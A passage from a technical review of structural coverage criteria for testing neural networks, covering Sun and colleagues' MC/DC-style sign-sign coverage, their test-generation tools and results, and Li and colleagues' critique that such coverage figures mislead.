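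Pairing a third test, (0.1, 0), with (0, −1) changes only the sign of c1, and both d1 and d3 change sign in response. The three tests therefore SS-cover (c1, d1) and (c1, d3), which is two of the nine pairs, or 22 per cent. The third test also exposes the swap, since the original network gives sums of 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4 and the scrambled one gives 0.4, −2 and 3.6. This one convenient example shows the kind of fault SS coverage is meant to find, but it doesn't establish that SS coverage finds more faults in general.

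(The sum at c2 is exactly zero for (0.1, 0), so the count relies on treating zero as on. The nearby input (0.1, −0.01) produces the same signs without a tie.)

The other seven pairs can also be covered. The eight inputs (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 1), (−20, −1), (−2, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1) and (3, −1) together SS-cover all nine pairs. This network therefore needs two tests for full neuron coverage and at most eight for full SS coverage between its hidden layers.

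The figure also depends on what the tester calls a feature. Suppose c1, c2 and c3 together form the only condition feature, and d1, d2 and d3 remain separate, which gives three pairs. The original two tests flip the whole condition feature, and d1 and d2 flip with it, so SS coverage is 67 per cent. The same tests scored zero when each neuron was its own feature. MC/DC has a similar weakness, because splitting one expression into two statements changes the number of tests needed, but there the programmer has already settled how the expression is written. The tester has to choose a network's features, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester reports how they were chosen.

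### Combinations and other kinds of network

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) argues that a criterion must capture combinations of neurons within a layer as well as each neuron's separate effect. This objection is reasonable when each feature is a single neuron. SS coverage only requires a condition neuron to affect the decision neuron under one setting of the other neurons in its layer, and a layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ such settings. In the toy network, switching c1 can flip d1 when c2 is on and c3 is off, but d1 stays on regardless of c1 when c2 is off and c3 is on. A tester who had covered (c1, d1) under the first setting would have no reason to try the second.

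But MC/DC also samples the combinations of conditions in code instead of trying them all, so it needs only about n + 1 tests for n conditions. In a neural network, the tester can recover some combinations by defining larger features, whose neurons have to flip together, but has to choose which combinations to include.

According to the same work, the MC/DC-style criteria assume a feedforward, fully connected network and cannot generalise to recurrent networks, which feed some of their own output back in, or to networks with attention. The criteria do not really need full connection. Sun and colleagues assume it to keep the presentation simple, and also apply the criteria to convolutional networks, where many neurons in adjacent layers are not connected and so do not affect each other. The feedforward assumption is more fundamental, because the definitions need a layer that acts only as the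 condition for the next. Huang and colleagues mention later efforts to extend network testing methods to recurrent networks.

### The number of pairs

If layer k has s_k neurons and the network has K layers, the number of single-neuron pairs is the sum of the products of adjacent layer sizes:

|O| = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + s_(K−1)s_K

The toy network has layers of 2, 3, 3 and 2 neurons, so it has 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 pairs. One of the digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has only 152 hidden neurons but 56,018 pairs, of which 52,528 involve the inputs. Sun and colleagues left those pairs out of their main results, leaving 3,490, because they would far outnumber the rest and because pairs near the input are easier to cover.

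Doubling the size of every layer doubles the number of goals for neuron coverage but quadruples the number of pairs. Two adjacent layers of 4,000 neurons have 16 million pairs between them. To reduce the number of pairs, Sun and colleagues suggest keeping only the ten condition neurons whose weights have the largest absolute values for each decision neuron. In the digit classifier, this leaves at most 950 pairs. They reason that conditions with larger weights probably have more influence. This is a sensible rough guide, but a neuron's contribution is its weight times its output, so a small weight on a very active neuron can matter more than a large weight on a barely active one.

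VS and VV coverage are easier to achieve than the number of pairs suggests. If the tester doesn't require the condition's value to change by a certain amount, two tests that cover a decision neuron with one condition cover it with every condition in the layer. Sun and colleagues set no such requirement in their experiments, so the 3,490 pairs reduce to 95 separate goals, one for each decision neuron. Without the requirement, the criteria give little information about which simpler feature affected the more complex one, which is what the pairs were meant to show.

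### The order of strength

SS coverage subsumes neuron coverage, because any test suite with full SS coverage also has full neuron coverage. Every hidden neuron belongs to at least one pair, as a condition or as a decision. Full SS coverage requires two tests in the suite between which both neurons in that pair change sign. Each hidden neuron therefore has a sign of +1 on one of the two tests, which is what neuron coverage requires.

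By the same argument, the neuron also has a sign of −1 on the other test, so full SS coverage requires tests that turn every neuron both on and off, as MC/DC would if the code gave each neuron its own if-statement. The reverse doesn't hold, because the tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) activate every hidden neuron but cover no pairs.

Sun and colleagues also claim that the earlier neuron-level criteria are all special cases of theirs. For boundary coverage, k-multisection coverage and top-k coverage, the proofs in their 2018 version rely on choosing a suitable value function g. For upper boundary coverage, for example, they let g return "true" when a neuron exceeds the highest value it reached on the training data. Any test suite with full SV coverage under that g must push every decision neuron past that maximum.

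The proofs are valid, but they mostly show how flexible the value function g is. With the twofold change that Sun and colleagues actually used for SV coverage, a neuron's value could go from 1 to 3 and satisfy the criterion without coming near its training maximum. SS coverage has no value function to adjust, and it does not guarantee boundary or multisection coverage.

Subsumption also holds only at complete coverage. A suite with 95 per cent SS coverage could still leave some neurons inactive, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that testers will rarely cover every pair.

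### Safety coverage

The team places "safety coverage" above SS coverage. It requires a test for every activation pattern that the network can produce. In slides for a talk, the team's Xiaowei Huang compares an activation pattern to an execution path through a program. Covering every path is usually infeasible for programs, and covering every activation pattern is even harder. The slides give an example with more than 2^10,000 patterns.

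That number is an upper limit, since many combinations of signs never occur together. The toy network's weights allow only 13 of the 64 conceivable patterns, one of which occurs only at the input (0, 0). Nobody can work this out for a large network, so a tester would not know how many patterns can occur. But even a tiny fraction of 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ is far too many tests.

Safety coverage subsumes SS coverage, which is easy to prove because SS coverage depends only on signs. If two inputs would SS-cover a pair, any two tests with the same two activation patterns as those inputs also cover it, and a suite with a test for every pattern contains two such tests. The tester has to leave out of the total any pairs that are impossible to cover, for instance because one of the neurons never switches on for any input. Safety coverage does not subsume VV coverage in the same way, because VV coverage may need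 two tests with the same pattern but different values.

The name comes from a rather different idea. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box and never look at its neurons. They take all images within a chosen distance of a given image and lay a grid over them, so that each pixel value can change only in steps of τ. Two further quantities decide how fine the grid must be:

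- ħ limits how fast the network's confidence in a class can change. Between two images the change is always less than ħ times the distance.
- ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label.

If τ is no more than 2ℓ/ħ, any image within τ/2 of a grid image differs from it in confidence by less than ℓ, so the two have the same label. Testing every grid image without finding an adversarial example would then prove that none exist within the chosen distance. However, there are too many grid images to test them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be about 10²³⁶ of them. Wicker and colleagues therefore search the grid selectively, and the guarantee holds only if the search runs to completion.

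Sun and colleagues replace each grid cell with the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. This fits their framework but loses the guarantee. While the activation pattern stays fixed, each output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Two such sums can cross inside the region, which can change the label, and one test there would not reveal it. Ruling out errors would require analysing the whole region mathematically, as formal verification does. The slides equate formal verification with going through all the patterns.

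Sun and colleagues argue that a useful criterion should be harder to complete than neuron coverage, which a few ordinary images can complete, and easier than safety coverage, which no one can complete. SS coverage does lie between the two, and its number of goals grows with the product of adjacent layer sizes instead of exponentially. But many other criteria would also lie between them, so this is a weak reason to prefer SS coverage. The scrambled network provides a better reason, because activating every neuron in it missed a mistake that switching one neuron at a time revealed.

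The requirement to switch one neuron at a time also makes the criterion hard to satisfy. Two separately taken photographs usually differ in the signs of many neurons in a layer, just as (0, 1) and (0, −1) differ in all three. A tester who wants high SS coverage between single neurons therefore usually has to construct the second input from the first.

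## Test generation and the results its authors reported

Sun and colleagues calculate the second input exactly for small ReLU networks and use a rougher search to find it for large ones.

### Solving for the nearest input

A ReLU network is hard to analyse as a whole because any neuron may be on or off. Once the tester fixes which neurons are on and which are off, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the network's input values plus a constant, and requiring a neuron to be on or off is a linear inequality. Finding the closest input that satisfies these inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

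*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* applies this to SS coverage. The tester starts from a test already in the suite and a pair of neurons that the suite does not yet cover:

1. Run the network on the test and record the sign of every neuron.
2. Keep the recorded signs in all layers before the condition's layer.
3. In the condition's layer, flip the sign of the condition neuron and keep the others.
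4. Flip the sign of the decision neuron, and leave all remaining neurons free.
5. Write these signs as linear constraints and have a solver find the nearest input that meets them, where distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

The toy network is small enough to do this by hand. Take the pair (c1, d1) and start from (0, −1), where c2 is on and c1, c3 and d1 are off. The new input (x, y) must switch on c1 and d1 without switching c2 or c3. Since c3 stays off, it adds nothing to d1, and the constraints are

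- c1 on: 4x + y ≥ 0
- c2 on: −2y ≥ 0
- c3 off: y − x < 0
- d1 on: 2(4x + y) − 7(−2y) = 8x + 16y ≥ 0

The nearest solution is (2/3, −1/3), which changes each coordinate by 2/3. The input (0.1, 0), which covered the same pair earlier, is further away, at a distance of 1.

Sun and colleagues write that linear programming is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this holds only for the starting test and the signs fixed in steps 2 and 3. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that a pair is impossible to cover. Suppose the tester had started from (0, 1), where c1, c3 and d1 are on and c2 is off. Covering the pair now means switching c1 and d1 off. But with c1 and c2 both off, d1 equals c3, which has to stay on, so the constraints contradict each other. The solver correctly finds no solution, although the pair is easy to cover from (0, −1). In deeper networks, the solver will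 also miss any solution that has a different sign in an earlier layer.

Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", uses concrete runs to choose starting points. In ordinary software, a concolic tool runs the program on a concrete input, picks a path that the run did not take, and solves for an input that takes it. For networks, the tool runs its existing tests and picks the goal that appears closest to being met. For SS coverage, it looks for a condition neuron whose sum is close to zero, after rescaling to make layers comparable. If the new input it generates is close enough to a known image, the tool adds it to the suite and repeats the process.

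Sun and colleagues timed their linear programs on three small networks. Each program had about 900 to 1,200 variables and 3,300 to 3,900 constraints, and took between half a second and one second to solve on a laptop. The largest of the three networks has 23,602 pairs, excluding the input layer, so one attempt at each pair would take nearly five hours.

### Searching along the gradient

Linear programming does not work with smooth activation functions and is too slow for networks with millions of neurons. In both cases, Sun and colleagues use the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

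The search starts from an image x₁ and creates x₂ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. If x₁ and x₂ cover the neuron pair, the search stops. If too many other neurons in the condition's layer have changed sign, it moves x₂ back towards x₁. Otherwise it moves x₂ further away. It adjusts the step size as it goes, and after a fixed number of steps without success it moves on to another image.

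Any pair of inputs that this search returns covers the feature pair, because the program checks the condition before stopping. The search is not guaranteed to find a pair when one exists, even for a given starting image, or to find the nearest suitable x₂. It works when a suitable x₂ lies along the path the gradient gives.

### When a test fails

Sun and colleagues judge the network's answers by comparing each new input with nearby labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if the network gives it the same label as some correctly labelled input x within a distance b, chosen by the tester. If x′ has correctly labelled inputs within that distance, but all of them have other labels, it fails and counts as an adversarial example.

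*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* uses a slightly stricter rule, which compares x′ only with the nearest labelled input. If x′ lies near both a 3 and an 8, it passes the first rule with either label, but it passes the stricter rule only if its label matches that of the nearer image. In that paper's experiments, b was 0.3 for changes measured by the largest pixel difference. That is a large change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), although the solver searches for the smallest change.

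### Ten digit networks

Sun and colleagues' main experiment in 2019 used ten fully connected networks with three to five hidden layers, all at least 97 per cent accurate on MNIST digits. They treated each neuron as a separate feature and generated tests by linear programming. The table gives SS coverage, followed by the percentage of test pairs that were adversarial under each criterion.

| Hidden layers | SS coverage | Adversarial, SS | Adversarial, VS | Adversarial, SV | Adversarial, VV |
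|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67, 22, 63 | 99.7% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 21.1% |
| 59, 94, 56, 45 | 98.5% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| 72, 61, 70, 77 | 99.4% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 98.4% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| 49, 61, 90, 21, 48 | 89.1% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 97, 83, 32 | 100% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 33, 95, 67, 43, 76 | 86.9% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
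| 78, 62, 73, 47 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| 87, 33, 62 | 100% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 | 86.7% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Coverage under the other three criteria was at least 93.9 per cent on every network. The three networks with SS coverage below 90 per cent all have five hidden layers, which fits the finding that pairs deeper in a network tend to be harder to cover. Most of the adversarial examples came from testing pairs in the middle layers.

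These results are good evidence that the method can reach high SS coverage on small networks, but weaker evidence that covering pairs is a good way to find errors. The experiment has no comparison group, such as equally small changes made without regard to coverage. The solver also looks for the smallest possible change, which Sun and colleagues chose to get good adversarial examples. Critics object that this search finds the errors whether or not the coverage goal helps.

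The percentage of tests that are adversarial has also varied a lot between experiments. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, a year earlier, only 0.02 per cent of the SS tests on MNIST were adversarial, compared with 13.93 per cent of the tests for plain neuron coverage. That experiment used a different network, started from 1,000 sampled images and tested only some of the neurons. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but the percentage from one set-up is evidently a poor predictor of the percentage from another.

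Sun and colleagues suggest judging a network's robustness from coverage and the adversarial percentage together: high coverage with few adversarial examples is a good sign. The last network in the table is then hard to place, because it has both the fewest adversarial examples under SS and the lowest SS coverage. They also plot how far each adversarial example is from the original image, since a network that only large changes can fool is more robust. (The published paper has this the wrong way round in one sentence, but Sun and colleagues state it correctly in the longer version.)

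They then repeated the SS experiment using only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. Coverage and the adversarial percentage changed by no more than about four percentage points on any of the ten networks. The restriction saves a lot of work, but the result doesn't show that large weights identify the important pairs, because the experiment did not include a comparison with ten randomly chosen condition neurons, which might have done as well.

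### Larger networks

Sun and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used the gradient search to generate tests. SS coverage exceeded 90 per cent, and on average 84.36 per cent of the tests were adversarial. In the earlier linear programming experiment on CIFAR-10, the figure was 0.36 per cent. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but the gradient search also starts from an FGSM image, which is already an attempt to fool the network. Decision neurons in deeper layers led to adversarial examples with smaller changes, and Sun and colleagues think this could help developers debug a network.

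The largest network they tested was VGG16, which classifies ImageNet photographs. Covering every pair of neurons was out of the question, so they sampled 2,000 feature pairs at random. Each decision feature was a single neuron, and each condition feature was an arbitrary set of neurons from the layer before, up to a maximum size:

| Maximum size of condition feature | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|
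| 0.1% of the layer | 10.5% |
| 0.5% of the layer | 13.6% |
| 1.0% of the layer | 14.6% |

Smaller features gave slightly fewer adversarial examples, but the changes to the images were also smaller. In a typical example, about half of the pixels changed by amounts too small to notice easily, and the network classified a traffic light as "lipstick". The experiment shows that the search can find covering pairs in a large network, but the paper gives no coverage figure to show how many of the network's pairs the search could cover.

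Another run on VGG16 used SV coverage and required the decision neuron to exceed its highest value on the training data. Of the tests generated, 22.7 per cent were adversarial, but the changes to the images were much larger than under SS. A higher percentage is not always better, because larger changes cause misclassification more often but also make it less certain that the original label is still correct.

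Sun and colleagues also examined whether testing could help developers choose between two networks. They trained a large convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons and a small one with 1,536, and tested neuron pairs between two combinations of feature maps. SS coverage was 99.7 per cent for the large network on both combinations and 100 per cent for the small one. The adversarial percentages were 1.6 and 1.5 for the large network, and 7.6 and 6.8 for the small one. An FGSM attack on the ordinary test images also caused more misclassifications in the small network.

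The adversarial percentage of the tests showed which network was more robust. Coverage did not, since it was almost identical for the two networks and marginally higher for the less robust one. FGSM alone gave the same ranking, so a developer who only wanted to compare the two would not have needed a coverage criterion.

### DeepConcolic

The team released its methods as a tool called DeepConcolic, which *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes. The user supplies a trained network and a dataset, and chooses a coverage criterion and a measure of distance. Depending on these choices, the tool generates tests using linear programming, a search that changes as few pixels as possible, a gradient method or random changes. It rejects inputs too far from the original and can also filter out those that look unlike the training data. It handles only feedforward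 classifiers, and its structural criteria work only on ReLU layers.

The tutorial includes runs on a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. In the run for neuron coverage, the tool started from one image that activated 36.5 per cent of the neurons. After 100 attempts, each changing as few pixels as possible, coverage had risen to 56.9 per cent. The run took less than a minute and produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial.

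Generating tests for SS coverage was much slower. A typical linear program had more than 100,000 constraints, and ten attempts took up to 15 minutes even with a fast commercial solver. They produced three new tests, found no adversarial examples and reached SS coverage of 0.003 per cent. The printed figures imply that there were about 116,000 goals and that the run met four of them. At that rate, covering the rest could take ten months.

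The run began with 100 images, yet the tool reported initial SS coverage of exactly 0 per cent. Berthier and colleagues explain that the tool does not compare the initial images with one another, partly because this would take too much computation. Its figure therefore does not exactly follow the formal definition of coverage, which counts any two tests in the suite.

DeepConcolic has since added criteria that summarise each layer by the few directions in which its outputs vary most, rather than by single neurons. These criteria divide each direction into intervals and record which intervals the tests reach. One of them also tracks which combinations of intervals in one layer occur with each interval in the next. It still relates simpler features to more complex ones, but no longer requires one feature to change while the others stay fixed.

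A system may tolerate a failure that DeepConcolic finds in one of its networks. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the tool to a system that follows vehicles in aerial video. Neural networks detect the vehicles, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion, predicts where each one will go next. The tool altered the images so that a network missed a vehicle. The system withstood some of these errors because its other parts compensated for them. It also showed uncertainty that could not have been found by analysing the networks alone, so testing only the networks can make a system look worse or better than it is.

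### Growing sets of digits

All the experiments so far evaluate tests by the adversarial examples among them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that test suites built around adversarial examples are a poor way to assess whether a network performs its task. They therefore ran an experiment using only natural inputs to see whether coverage reflects how much of that task a test suite exercises.

The researchers measured the coverage of the ten digit-recognition networks using the 10,000 MNIST validation images. They started with all the images of 0, then added all the images of 1, and so on up to all ten digits. If recognising each digit is one tenth of a network's job, the first set exercises 10 per cent of it, the second 20 per cent, and the last all of it. Coverage under a good structural criterion should rise along with these percentages.

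Neuron coverage was above 90 per cent on every network with images of the digit 0 alone, so it could increase very little when the other nine digits were added. Multisection coverage with two sections per neuron followed the same pattern. SS coverage rose roughly linearly as digits were added, at a different rate for each network, and reached at most about 30 per cent with all ten.

This is the paper's best evidence that SS coverage measures something useful in ordinary data. It at least shows that natural images do not achieve full SS coverage, although they do achieve full neuron coverage. The same networks reached the earlier figures of 86.7 to 100 per cent with generated tests, so most of that coverage came from inputs the solver had constructed.

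The wider conclusion, that SS coverage is a good proxy for "functional coverage", depends on three more assumptions that Sun and colleagues state: the validation set represents what the developer wants, each label is one function of the network, and all labels are about equally complex. The second assumption is strong, because a network that recognises neat 7s may still fail on crossed or slanted ones, and the experiment counts recognising all of these as one function.

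A more serious problem is that the number of images grows with the number of digits, from about 1,000 for 0 alone to 10,000 for all the digits. Since SS coverage compares every pair of images, the number of comparisons grows about a hundredfold, from roughly 500,000 to 50 million. Coverage might have risen a good deal even if the extra 9,000 images had also been 0s. The experiment would have to keep the number of images fixed to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

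### DNNCov

Usman, Sun and colleagues later ran a test of that kind with a tool called DNNCov. It measures how well an existing test suite covers a network under six kinds of criteria, including all four MC/DC-style ones. It also counts how many tests cover each item and displays the results on a diagram of the network. Unlike DeepConcolic, DNNCov does not generate tests.

They first measured the coverage of standard test sets on three digit networks, a CIFAR-10 network called ResNet20, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway:

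| Network | SS | SV | VS | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5.77% | 63.46% | 23.08% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 44.17% | 35.68% | 58.20% | 67.21% |
| LeNet-5 | 10.62% | 8.40% | 13.71% | 15.23% |
| ResNet20 | 24.66% | 51.58% | 52.20% | 99.63% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 27.60% | 28.65% | 41.67% | 46.88% |

As in the 2019 experiment, no network comes close to complete SS coverage. The same 10,000 digits give 5.77 per cent on LeNet-1 and 44.17 per cent on LeNet-4, although the two networks have nearly the same accuracy. This difference may have more to do with how each network is built than with how well it has been tested, which casts doubt on Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers could prefer a network on which most criteria give high coverage.

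For the test of variety, they drew sets of 800 digit images from one, two, three, five, seven or ten classes. SS and SV coverage were 0 per cent for every set, and neuron coverage at a threshold of zero was always 100 per cent. Coverage was highest with ten classes in all 11 other settings they tried, including VS and VV coverage and finer forms of neuron coverage.

This doesn't refute the 2019 result, because the network was different and the features were feature maps instead of single neurons. If every neuron in a map has to change sign while the rest of the layer keeps its signs, two natural images will hardly ever qualify. But the rise in SS coverage did not reappear once the number of images was fixed, and several cheaper criteria did respond to variety. (The published graph rescales each criterion to its own range, so a tiny increase can look as large as a big one.)

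Usman and colleagues also tested whether coverage responds to inputs that expose faults. They took 1,000 ordinary digit images and replaced up to 10 per cent of them with FGSM adversarial images. Coverage rose in 10 of the 14 settings, including SS coverage, while VV coverage was already full and could not rise. They then trained a network with a backdoor that makes it classify any image with a white square in the corner as a 7. When they replaced up to 10 per cent of the test images with ones carrying the square, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 per cent. Coverage rose in five settings, all using neuron-level criteria such as boundary and multisection coverage. It did not rise for any of the MC/DC-style criteria, and SV and VS coverage fell. They conclude that many structural criteria respond to neither the variety of a test suite nor its ability to reveal defects.

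Counting how often tests cover each item can reveal differences between suites with the same coverage percentage. VV coverage stayed at 100 per cent when FGSM images replaced a tenth of the digits, but the average number of input pairs that covered each feature pair rose from about 35,200 to 44,300. Usman and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the suite with FGSM images may reveal more defects. That suite did contain more inputs that the network got wrong, but a higher count could equally come from many near-identical tests.

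## The case that structural coverage misleads

Sun and colleagues took the adversarial examples among their generated tests as a sign that the MC/DC-style criteria are useful. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that such results are more likely to come from searches aimed at adversarial examples than from high coverage. Their argument rests on a difference between neural networks and human-written programs.

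### What one test can stand for

Programmers write a branch because some inputs need different treatment. Suppose a program adds a surcharge to parcels over 20 kilograms. If the surcharge is wrong, every heavy parcel gets the wrong price, so testing one heavy parcel exposes the mistake. If that parcel's price is right, that is some evidence that the other heavy parcels are priced correctly too.

In a follow-up paper, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, the same group (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) names two properties that make code coverage work. Homogeneity means that inputs that run the same part of a program either all cause an error or none do, so testing one of them is enough. Diversity means that a test suite with high coverage has to reach the rarely used parts, which may contain rare errors.

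In real programs, the inputs that take a given branch are only roughly homogeneous. If the programmer had written "20 or more" instead of "over 20", only a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms would get the wrong price, and most tests of the branch would pass. But the branch exists because someone thought heavy parcels should be priced differently.

Nobody chose the point at which a neuron switches on, so the images that switch it on may have nothing in common that matters for the task. The network may get some of them right and others wrong, so a correct answer on one is little evidence about the rest.

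Li and colleagues put the point in statistical terms. Let H be 1 if the system is right on a randomly chosen input and 0 if it is wrong, and let Z be the group that the input falls into, such as a branch. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The first term on the right is the variation within groups, and the second is the variation between the groups' success rates. Sampling every group in proportion to its size removes the uncertainty from the second term but not from the first.

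Suppose a system is right on 90 per cent of inputs, so that Var(H) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the system is a program with one faulty branch that handles 10 per cent of inputs and always fails, the first term is zero. One test per branch then shows exactly which inputs fail. If the system is a network that fails on 10 per cent of the inputs in every group, the second term is zero, and a tester learns no more from covering all the groups than from running the same number of random inputs. Real networks presumably fall between these cases, so the usefulness of a coverage criterion depends on how much error rates differ between its groups.

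### Adversarial examples throughout the cells

A coverage criterion divides a network's possible behavior into small cells, such as sections of each neuron's range. In what they call a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while the available natural inputs were very sparse.

If adversarial examples are everywhere, reaching a new cell doesn't explain why a search found one of them. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in any cell. A hundred attempts will then find ten adversarial examples on average, whether they are spread over a hundred cells or all made in one. Coverage and the number of adversarial examples found may still rise together, but only because both rise with the number of attempts.

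The sparsity of natural inputs is easy to believe if a cell is a combination of neuron outputs. Splitting the range of each of LeNet-5's 268 neurons into just two sections gives 2²⁶⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰, and the 10,000 MNIST test images can occupy at most 10,000 of them. (Many of the combinations can never occur. Multisection coverage also counts each neuron's sections separately, and natural images can fill most of those.)

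Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, summarise two further criticisms. The first is that using coverage to generate adversarial examples has no advantage over conventional attacks such as FGSM. The second is that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples, because a cell already covered by a test can still contain them, and too fine for natural errors, because these are rare. A network with 97 per cent accuracy gets only 300 of the 10,000 digits wrong, and filling cells at random is a poor way to find them.

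Some of the proponents' own results fit this explanation. Pei and colleagues' search found fewer disagreements when they switched on its coverage term. The gradient search that Sun and colleagues used on larger networks starts from an FGSM image. A comparison in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) also supports this explanation. Adding 5,000 natural images to a test suite raised multisection coverage from 58.53 to 64.50 per cent, slightly more than the 63.83 per cent reached by adding 5,000 adversarial images to the same suite. A rise in coverage after adding adversarial images therefore does not show that the criterion has detected anything special about them.

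Counting failures can also mislead because several failures may share one cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many test inputs fail because of the same underlying problem in the network, and groups similar failures to estimate the number of distinct faults. If a search produces a thousand adversarial examples, they may all result from a single fault.

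Li and colleagues also ran initial experiments on natural inputs and found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. This may be more damaging to the case for structural coverage than the result about adversarial examples, because natural inputs are the ones a network is meant to handle. Initial experiments can't settle the matter, and other researchers have since run much larger studies.

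Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) say in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that their results falsify this finding. They described each digit image by four properties: which digit it is, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on a map produced by a second network trained to compress images. They then trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99 to 17 per cent, while the share of property pairs from the upright digits that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28 per cent.

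This doesn't refute the critique of structural coverage, because none of the four properties concerns the neurons of the classifier under test. Cody and colleagues argue that looking at the data is equivalent to looking at the input layer, but they accept that the critique may be right about criteria such as those in *DeepGauge*. Rotation also changes both numbers, and in their initial experiments the correlation disappeared when they left out the map.

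More interestingly, the classifier failed more often on some groups than on others. At a 45-degree rotation, it recognised 49 per cent of the images whose property pairs all occurred in the upright data, but only 18 per cent of those with at least one new pair. Coverage needs this kind of variation between groups. Here it came from properties that people had mostly chosen for their meaning, which makes them more like a programmer's branches than a neuron's threshold.

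### Why single-neuron coverage favours near-copies

Even without a search aimed at adversarial examples, SS coverage between single neurons pushes tests towards small changes. It requires two inputs between which exactly one neuron in the condition's layer changes sign. Suppose the layer has n neurons, and each changes sign between two natural inputs with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that one particular neuron changes and the other n − 1 do not is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n neurons could be the one that changes, so the chance of exactly one change is

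P = 0.1n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

For n = 50 this is about 0.029, or one pair of inputs in 35. For n = 500 it is about 7 in 10²². Of the nearly 50 million pairs of MNIST test images, a tester could expect about 1.4 million to be suitable for the smaller layer and none for the larger one. The tester would need about 52 billion natural images to expect one suitable pair for the larger layer, and the decision neuron would also have to change sign between the two images in that pair.

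VS and VV coverage are no easier to achieve in this respect, because both require every neuron in the condition's layer to keep its sign. If each of the layer's n neurons independently has a 0.9 chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.005 for 50 neurons and about 1 in 10²³ for 500.

The value of 0.1 is illustrative but plausible. The overlaps that Pei and colleagues measured in LeNet-5 imply that about 7 per cent of neurons switch between two images of the same digit and about 28 per cent between images of different digits. They counted a neuron as active when its value exceeded a threshold, which is not quite the same as checking its sign. With 0.28 in place of 0.1, the chance for a layer of 50 neurons falls to about 1.4 in a million.

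Assuming that neurons switch independently is a much bigger simplification. Neurons often respond to the same patterns and so tend to switch together, so some pairs of images will switch far fewer neurons than the average pair does. Suppose one natural pair in a thousand were nearly identical, with a probability of only 0.002 that any given neuron switches. The chance for 500 neurons would then be about 4 in 10,000 instead of 7 in 10²². The smaller figure is therefore not a realistic estimate, but the calculation is meant to show that suitable pairs are mostly near-copies, and almost all of them still are in this version.

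If each of the n neurons in a layer switches independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one switch is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest at p = 1/n, where it is about 37 per cent for both 50 and 500 neurons. A tester is therefore most likely to get exactly one switch by using two inputs between which one neuron switches on average, and the obvious way to make such a pair is to change an image slightly.

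SS coverage doesn't strictly require a small change, because it restricts the signs in one layer and not the distance between the inputs. In the toy network, where all biases are zero, doubling an input, however large, leaves every sign unchanged. But Sun and colleagues used linear programs to find the nearest solution, so both the criterion and the solver favour the kind of input in which adversarial examples are common.

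### Replies

Sun and colleagues do not mention the critique in their paper from the same year, but one of their points could be used to answer it. They regard adversarial examples as a prominent safety concern. On this view, a network that classifies a traffic light as "lipstick" after a barely visible change has failed, and it hardly matters how the tester found the image.

That is a good defence of the tests, provided that the correct label hasn't changed, but not of the coverage figure, because a tester who only wants adversarial examples can run an attack without measuring coverage.

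Li and colleagues also question how much individual failures matter. They argue that a network gives only a probable answer, and that developers expect it to be wrong on a small share of inputs. A single failure hardly helps with debugging because nobody can trace it to a particular neuron. A network's performance is also meaningful only in the setting where people use it, so Li and colleagues prefer to estimate its accuracy on data from that setting.

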